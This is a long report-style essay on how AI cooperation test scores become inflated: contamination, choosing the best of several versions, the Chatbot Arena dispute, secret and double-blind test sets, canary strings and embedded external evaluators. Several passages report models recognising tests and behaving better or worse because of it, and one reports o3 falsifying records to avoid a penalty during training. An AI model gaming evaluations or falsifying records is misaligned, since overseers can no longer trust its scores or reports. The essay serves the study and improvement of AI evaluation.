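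The rise in team success alone would have made the agents look better at cooperating. To guard against this, testers can record how often agents perform the costly helpful act as well as how often the group succeeds. They can also change any regularity that makes the act unnecessary. Malenfant developed an alternative method that trains agents on pairs of games differing only in the hidden fact, and rewards an agent for finding out that fact only if doing so improves the result. Agents trained this way kept paying for information in all three versions of the game.

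### Training on a held-out measure by accident

A held-out measure is useful only as long as nobody trains on it, and developers sometimes do so by accident. AI companies have reason to keep a model's written reasoning away from the training reward, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed this reasoning to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function receives. If 8 percent are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000, but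 99 percent of such inspections would miss an error that affects 0.01 percent. A measure can also become a training target without any technical error. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note that developers turn misbehavior they catch in real use into new tests, and then work to improve the results. Developers could end up using an audit test of cooperation, built from real negotiations that went wrong, to guide the next model's training.

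### Training on one game and testing on others

A few research groups have trained models on social dilemmas and measured transfer to other games. In *The Memory Curse*, seven models played four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Showing the models more game history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers then trained an adapter for one of the affected models, Mistral 7B, using written reasoning from only the public goods game. They selected passages that considered long-term benefits, regardless of the move that followed, but 98 percent of those passages ended in cooperation.

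The table gives cooperation rates when the model could see the previous 80 rounds. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who can then return part of the proceeds.

| Game | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 |
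| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Dividing each gain by the gain on the public goods game gives a transfer of 1.3 for the trust game, 1.6 for the traveler's dilemma and 0.3 for the prisoner's dilemma. The last figure is misleadingly low because the model already cooperated 85 percent of the time and then reached the maximum. Results for the traveler's dilemma were less stable than for the other games. With some shorter histories, 12 to 25 percent of runs collapsed into defection.

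The options had different labels in different games, so the model can't simply have memorized a label. But it may have learned to cooperate regardless of circumstances, since nearly all the training passages ended that way. The games can't rule this out because the model always played against copies of itself. Testing it against an opponent that always defects would help separate the two explanations, because a player that thinks ahead should stop cooperating, while one that cooperates out of habit would continue and lose. The three other games are also well known, so the study measured transfer only to other published games.

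*MoralReason* (2025) raises a similar objection to earlier work by Tennant and colleagues, who rewarded a model for following moral principles in games and found that the behavior carried over to similar games. The training and test games were so alike, and the training so long, that the result is weak evidence of general moral behavior.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests whether training transfers to less similar tasks. The researchers trained a model on purely numerical games, with no moral language, then observed it in interactive environments with unrelated content. In the best case, harmful actions fell by 35 percent. The training worked only when it used repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not transfer. Avoiding harm isn't the same as cooperating, but the result suggests that the choice of training game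 can determine whether a gain transfers.

### Ordinary post-training and long histories

Post-training unrelated to social dilemmas can also change how a model plays them. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven families of open models: the base model after pretraining, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and the model after further training by the developer using preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played seven dilemmas against each other for 200 rounds. Each copy could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

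The table shows how cooperation changed when the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, averaged over the six games with two options.

| Checkpoint | Change in cooperation (points) | Families with a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| After further training | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the additional decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Its size is uncertain because there were only seven families. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The further training added another 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

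The fine-tuned models also cooperated less overall. In one game, each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When the total benefit was 2.4 times the amount given up and 40 rounds were visible, base models cooperated 54 percent of the time. The rate was 16 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 12 percent after further training.

The base models may have been steady partly because their choices weren't very sensitive to the details of the game. They still paid 54 percent of the time when the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, and a model that doesn't respond to the payoffs could easily fail to respond to the history too. But other results suggest they weren't choosing at random. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost, their cooperation fell from 81 to 70 percent as the cost rose. Two of the seven base models also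 cooperated 6 to 8 points less when they were shown a longer history.

A test made up of single decisions would miss the effect of history because it includes none. It can even rank two checkpoints in the wrong order. The next table compares the checkpoint after further training with the one after supervised fine-tuning. A positive number means further training made the models more cooperative.

| Game | Single decision (points) | Repeated play, 40 rounds visible (points) |
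|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Sharing a common resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |

In each of these games, a developer who tested only single decisions would have reported that the further training increased cooperation. These results are averages over seven families that varied widely, and the volunteer's dilemma was the only game in which the comparison shifted in the same direction in all of them.

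Short matches offer limited protection. In a ten-round match, like most of those in Affonso's study, a model has at most nine earlier rounds of history. An agent that orders from the same supplier every day could accumulate far more within a few weeks.

Liu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the history from that of the partner's responses. They gave different checkpoints the same records of past public goods games, told them that the game would probably continue, and asked for one decision. With the records hidden, models contributed about 58 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 63 percent after further training. Both figures were about 42 percent when the records were visible. Seeing the history removed the advantage of the further training, even though no partner could respond.

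Later training can raise a score without fixing this weakness. The researchers tested one model family at seven stages of training. A late stage that taught the model to follow instructions raised cooperation in single decisions and in repeated play with short and long histories. However, the model's cooperation still fell more than its base version's when it could see a longer history.

Training a model to reason may also have unintended effects on cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared existing models in six economic games and found that reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce social norms. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because finished models can differ in other ways. But if training on mathematics can lower a cooperation score, a developer that later reports a gain should say which earlier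 version it compared against.

### Whether test-like training teaches test recognition

A model that has practiced on thousands of artificial dilemmas may learn to tell them apart from real work. Suppose that every training scenario includes an urgent goal and a conveniently placed secret, and that the model earns a reward for behaving well. Two rules would fit this training equally well:

- Behave well everywhere.
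- Behave well when the prompt contains an urgent goal and a convenient secret.

The two rules lead to different behavior only outside the training data, so the data can't favor either one. In a cooperation test, the telltale features might be a list of payoffs, two neutral labels and an unnamed opponent. Redwood Research warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that superficially resemble them, might make a model more aware of being tested. This could happen if a developer generates the honeypots and the similar examples by the same process, and that process differs from real use.

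Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain some evidence about the effects of such training. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary that quotes that model's card, explains that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots but did not do so with Opus 4.5. Anthropic also removed some parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged models to reason about being tested. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with test recognition in both models, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often, while Opus 4.5's behavior hardly changed.

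Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing them, as one would expect if it had learned the second rule. The comparison doesn't prove that the honeypot prompts were responsible, since Anthropic also changed other parts of the training. Suppressing the signals may have affected more than test recognition.

Opus 4.5 could still recognize tests. In Anthropic's own evaluations, it mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that this came partly from training the model to think about the motives behind a prompt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference between the two models. The UK AI Security Institute gave both models research tasks that they could sabotage. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases,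 compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. When the models reasoned first, the figures were 17.1 and 36.3 percent. But when the researchers asked directly which interactions were tests, Opus 4.5 was at least as accurate as Sonnet 4.5, and 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate in some settings.

Test recognition can also grow without any test-like training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that was meant only to improve its abilities and contained no scenarios like those in alignment tests. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. One of the scenarios they examined more closely was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in another scenario o3 referred increasingly often to grading and oversight while its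 reasoning stayed about the same length.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of two Olmo 3 models at several stages of training for signs that the models recognized tests. The base models' activity already differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations. The difference became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable. Answers with at least a weak sign that the model suspected a test rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent of the total in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 percent in the larger one.

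It is therefore still unknown how much training on test-like scenarios contributes to a model's ability to recognize tests. To measure this, a developer could train one copy of a model on scenarios like the test and another on something like Anthropic's advice data, until both scored equally well on the test. If the first copy then recognized tests more often, the difference would be due to the training data.

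### Recognition can raise or lower a score

Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that recognizing a test can make a model look better than it is. It can also make a model look worse if the model misjudges what the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that recognizes an alignment test but concludes that it should obey every instruction, including dangerous ones. During o3's training, reasoning about grading and oversight accompanied both good and bad behavior. In many of the tests where such reasoning was common, misbehavior stayed high or increased. In a prisoner's dilemma, one model might defect because it assumes the grader counts points, while another might cooperate because it assumes the grader values kindness.

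A model might misbehave because it has inferred that researchers are looking for misbehavior. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose this as an alternative to the view that models hide their real goals during tests. Even when told they were in real use, models judged 15 to 55 percent of the interactions to be tests. They suspected a test 13 to 27 percentage points more often when a prompt had the technical style of an AI researcher. After the researchers trained models to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to please, the models responded more strongly to signs of a test.

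These results show that a statement in the prompt doesn't remove a model's suspicion, and that eagerness to please and sensitivity to test cues are connected. They don't show that any model misbehaved to please researchers. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could not distinguish a wish to please from strategic deception. Still, testers who find that a model recognized a cooperation test should not assume that its true cooperation rate is lower than its score.

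When a model mentions being tested less often, the change is also hard to interpret. In one scenario, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Near the end of its abilities training, it reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9 percent of cases and misbehaved in 95.2 percent. In the released version, the figures were 2.7 and 0.7 percent. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped writing about grading, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. A tester therefore can't assume that a model took the game for a real situation just because it didn't mention a test.

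## How choosing among versions inflates a score, and which rules limit it

A developer can raise a reported cooperation score without training the model on any games. Near the end of development, the developer usually has several candidate versions, made with different data or settings, and has to release one. If it runs the cooperation test on all of them and publishes only the best result, that result will tend to be too high, even when the versions are equally cooperative.

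### What noise adds to the best result

A cooperation rate measured on a limited number of decisions is partly luck. Suppose every version would cooperate 60 percent of the time in the long run, and each plays 400 independent decisions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the long-run rate, is then

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400) = 0.0245

or about 2.4 percentage points. A single result is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of ten is almost always too high. If the results follow a bell curve, then on average

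best result = true rate + c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | c | Best result, 400 decisions each (%) | Best result, 100 decisions each (%) | Chance that the 95% interval lies entirely above the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 50% |
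| 50 | 2.25 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 72% |

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test configurations. But the usual confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the best of several versions, because it assumes that the developer took one measurement and reported it. With 27 equally good versions, the interval around the best result misses the true rate about half the time.

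The column for 100 decisions is often more realistic, even for a test with 400. For example, if the correlation between any two moves in a match is one third, 40 matches of ten rounds carry only as much information as 100 independent decisions. Going from 10 to 50 versions adds only 0.7 standard errors to the inflation, while quadrupling the number of decisions halves the standard error.

Removing this bias takes only one more test run. The developer picks a version, runs the test on it again, and reports only the second result, which will be 60 percent on average. This works only if the developer commits in advance to publishing the rerun. If it can keep rerunning the test until it likes the result, it is again choosing the best of several results.

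### Versions that really differ

Candidate versions are rarely identical, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose their long-run rates vary around 60 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each plays 400 decisions as before. The variance of the measured rates is the sum of the real variance and the variance from noise, 9 + 6 = 15, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The best of ten then scores 66.0 percent on average, and its lead of 6.0 points divides in the same proportion as the variance:

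real difference: 6.0 × 9/15 = 3.6 points

noise: 6.0 × 6/15 = 2.4 points

A rerun would remove the 2.4 points. The other 3.6 would remain, because this version really does cooperate more in these games. But if it leads only because it responds well to payoff tables, the 3.6 points are also score inflation, and rerunning the same games can't reveal that.

Repeated selection can have much larger effects. A developer might make ten variants of the winner, test them, pick the best and start again from there. If the variants differ as much each time, five rounds raise the long-run rate on the known games by about 18 points, even though no version trained on a game. Developers do something similar whenever they compare training datasets by their test scores, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their honeypots.

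### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popularity. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The ranking does not measure cooperation, but the statistical problem is the same.

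In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unannounced models, they also collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and counted each company's anonymous versions. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten and the startup Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Companies could withdraw versions that did badly, and those scores never appeared.

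The researchers then tried it themselves, submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the better of two results. Judging from the published intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so picking the higher of the two would add about 6 points on average.

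The two sides disagree much more about the effect of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily. It calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

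Much of this disagreement is about which gains to count. LMArena's 11 points are the part due to noise, and are roughly what one would expect from that many votes. The simulation also lets the versions differ in real strength, which can produce a much bigger gain. LMArena considers that gain legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument has some merit when the aim is to please voters, but it is weaker for a cooperation test, since the version that does best in the games may not be the most cooperative in use.

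LMArena's defense also depends on a constant supply of new votes. A cooperation test with a fixed set of games has no such supply, so its score stays inflated until someone runs it again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the operators had failed to address the cherry-picking. He asked for a note beside each top model showing how many versions its developer had tested and all their scores.

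Private tests also give developers prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues received 5.9 percent of the test prompts with one version on the site and 19.4 percent with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. Even so, a developer that submits many versions to a cooperation test could collect the prompts and train on them.

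Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Cohere began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of its models less often than rival models. The count of Meta's versions doesn't depend on the researchers' motives, however, and LMArena did not dispute it.

### Whether the tested model was the released one

Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 raised a separate problem because the version that did so well on Chatbot Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the model Meta released for download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it for the voters. The released version later ranked below several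 older models, including GPT-4o.

The two companies disagreed about whether Meta had broken a rule. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. In heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta describes it as one of several versions it was trying out, optimized for chat. The article also says that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta had labeled this one experimental, according to the article, but nothing told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

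The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from before a release count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. But companies may still test several unreleased versions anonymously, and Arena still shares those results only with them.

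Arena also lets the provider choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In a cooperation test, this would give providers a lot of room to inflate their scores. Ye and colleagues found that changing only the format of a persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points.

### Four rules and their human counterparts

These cases suggest four rules for anyone who reports a cooperation score. Each has a rough equivalent in human testing.

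| Rule for a cooperation test | What it prevents | Closest rule for people |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version before testing | Changing the model in response to its results | Candidates register for a date and take the exam once |
| Test the released version with its real instructions | Reporting the score of a specially prepared model | Supervisors check that the right person is taking the exam |
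| Report every version tested, with its score | Hiding the weaker results | The testing organization records every attempt |
| Disclose any training on similar scenarios | Passing off practice on the test as a general improvement | Publishers document how much coaching changes scores |

To fix a version, the developer can register a digital fingerprint of the model's files with the tester before the first game. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. The developer should register the system prompt, tools and reasoning settings at the same time. If the model behaves differently under different customers' instructions, a single score can't cover all of them, so the tester should report the main configurations separately.

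If a developer reports every version it tested, readers can correct for noise. Suppose a developer reports 66 percent from 400 independent decisions and says it tested ten versions. If the versions were equally good, noise would account for about 1.54 × 2.4 = 3.7 of those points. The full list of scores is more useful than the number of versions alone. If the ten scores vary no more than chance would produce, the winner's lead is probably luck, whereas a much wider spread suggests real differences. The list should also include the checkpoints the developer tested during training, since it may have used their scores to decide when to stop.

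The hardest rule to define is one that requires developers to disclose training similar to the test. Nearly every model's training data includes text about the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer can't list everything that resembles it. A workable rule would require developers to disclose whether they deliberately trained on social dilemmas, transcripts of such games or scenarios written to imitate the test, and whether they used cooperation scores to choose data or checkpoints. Readers need this information to decide which other measures could confirm a gain.

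### Why developers are harder to bind than candidates

Retake rules work for people because the testing organization controls the exam. A candidate has to come to a test center, and each attempt takes a day and leaves a record. Programs commonly require a waiting period or limit the number of attempts, and they give repeat candidates a different form of the exam. But a developer can run published games on its own computers as often as it likes without anyone outside knowing, so a model may well have played them a thousand times before its first recorded attempt.

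Practice also affects people and models differently. Scharfen's meta-analysis found no further gain for people after the third attempt. For models, the best of N results keeps rising slowly as N grows, and repeated selection can keep adding real gains on the known games until the score reaches its maximum. If training lowers a model's score, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and try something else, while a person who prepares badly for an exam can't return to their earlier state. The developer can also run many such attempts at once.

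The most important difference is that the developer can change the test-taker itself. Coaching raised medical school candidates' scores on a situational judgment test by about half a standard deviation but otherwise changed the candidates little. *The Memory Curse* reports that a modest amount of training on a public goods game raised a model's cooperation from 50 to almost 100 percent. A developer can also test one version and release another, whereas the candidate who passes an exam is the one who enrolls.

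A developer's promise not to practice therefore gives less assurance than a candidate's, because outsiders have almost no way to check it. Rules on version identity are easier to enforce, because once a model is public, anyone with access can rerun the test and compare the results, provided the developer has published the settings. Enforcing the rules on private attempts and similar training requires someone who can see the developer's records.

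### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators began to get this kind of access in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company knows. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without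 revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. These records would show how many versions a developer had tested and whether it had trained on scenarios like the test.

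| Assessor at OpenAI | Relevant part of the work | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to its checkpoints and records | Covers only this run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, over four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
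| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce's work comes closest to addressing inflated scores. Its staff will review unpublished alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises a public account of what its staff asked to see and what OpenAI refused. However, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which usually include the versions a developer tested and rejected. It might therefore find a long list of rejected versions and be unable to publish their scores.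 The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The pilot was due to start in early December, so it has produced no results yet.

Critics consider the assessors' access at OpenAI too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the company approves the members of some of the teams and can choose which employees they speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to conversations matters for checking a cooperation score because a log of test runs may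 not show why the developer preferred one version. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to avoid helping others move faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the assessment was separate from the new program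 for embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower rights there.

The same defense would be weak for the number of versions tested, which tells a competitor very little about how to build a model. A detailed description of the training scenarios is more sensitive, but an evaluator could state that the developer used social dilemmas without publishing any of them. Agreements could exempt both facts from redaction in advance. None of the announced assessments focuses on cooperation scores, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

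The law adds little, since neither the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish how many versions it tried on a behavioral test or whether it tuned the model toward such a test. The EU code is voluntary, and its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to evaluate severe risks with scientific rigor. One could read that as including checks for contamination, but only in tests of those risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk, but claims about bargaining or sharing would rarely fall under that rule. A company that plans to let a model negotiate on its behalf can still ask in the purchase contract for the number of versions tried and whether the model was tuned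 toward the test.

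## How to keep test games secret and new

A tester can make games harder to train on in four ways: publish nothing, publish some examples and hold back the rest, publish everything with a tag that lets developers leave it out of training, or write new games for every test. These methods protect particular games but don't hide the fact that a cooperation test rewards cooperation, so they work better against contamination than against developer tuning.

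### Publishing nothing

Games that never appear online can't end up in pretraining text by accident. A tester can keep them secret from the developer of an open-weight model by downloading the model and running it privately. But many leading models are available only through the developer's own service, which receives every prompt as plain text. Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, cite a review of 255 papers which estimated that more than 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks had reached the most widely used models, though not all of them necessarily entered training data. Developers can promise not to store test prompts or train on them, but even an honest developer could do so by mistake.

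Google and several partners tried a technical solution in 2026. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, either the tester previously had to hand over the prompts or the developer had to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way around this that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory:

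1. One party rents the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it.
2. Both parties check that this is the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out, and approves the run.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

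In the first pilot, the nonprofit evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. A cooperation test could work the same way, with the game software inside the enclave.

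The protection still depends on trusting that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the software report. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and nobody could fully check it, but AVERI agreed to go ahead. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

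### Secrecy for people and for models

People who take an exam leave with only what they remember, which may not be much, but a developer's server receives an exact copy of every prompt. A large pool of games also gives less protection than a large pool of exam questions, because one run on the developer's server exposes every game in the run. If a single copy gets online, it can enter the training data of every later model from every developer, whereas a leaked exam helps only the candidates who find and study it.

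But models are easier to retest than people, who remember some of a test and may do better the second time. A model's weights don't change during a test, so each new conversation starts from the same state, as long as the tester turns off any memory feature and the developer doesn't train on the logs. The tester can therefore run one secret game hundreds of times, change the payoffs or the order of the options, and measure the effect on the same model.

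A tester with new games can also run them on last year's version of a model, which won't have practiced them either. An exam board can't retest last year's candidates as they were then. A version saved before anyone wrote the game can't have been contaminated by it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that use this principle and keep adding material newer than the models' training data. The tester has to record the exact version, because a developer may update a model without changing its name.

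A sensible approach is to use secret games for only one round of testing. The tester runs all the models in the same week, so that no developer has time to train on the games before its own model is tested, and then retires the games. This requires a steady supply of new ones.

### Publishing some games and holding back the rest

AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplied AVERI's prompts, has a public part and a private part. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. The public prompts show readers what the test is like, and comparing a model's results on the two parts can reveal contamination. If a tester randomly splits a set of games into public and private halves, a model that has seen none of them should cooperate about equally often in both. A clearly different rate on the public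 half suggests that the model has seen those games.

However, equal rates don't rule out score inflation, because training on imitations of the public games may change the score on both halves.

Published items can also leak into a test while it is running if the model can search the web. In a web research test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right.

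Some benchmarks publish the questions and hide only the answers. This is of little use for a cooperation test, which has no secret answers, so the games themselves have to be hidden. Even a mostly private test can be open to a developer, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's contract had required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

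In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check. Epoch AI also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. For a cooperation test, the tester has to hold back whole games, because a developer can train on a game once it has the prompt. Anyone judging a score from a private set should ask who paid for the set, who owns it and who has seen it.

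### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique tag that test authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced one in 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings* explains that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own tags, so that developers who already filtered for it would catch those benchmarks too. A tag takes almost no effort to add and leaves the test open to inspection.

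There is little evidence that developers consistently filter out tagged files. The same post reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned the BIG-bench string, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone doesn't prove that, because it also appears in blog posts about benchmarks. But a model that can recite the string must have trained on some text containing it, so the developer either didn't filter for the string or missed some of the text that included it.

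Google deliberately searches for the contents of tests instead of the tag. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Google's Dave Orr confirmed this. A commenter on the canary post who has direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it also catches copied questions that have lost their tag. The post argues that some material is hard to filter out efficiently without the tag. Both sides would prefer developers to use both methods.

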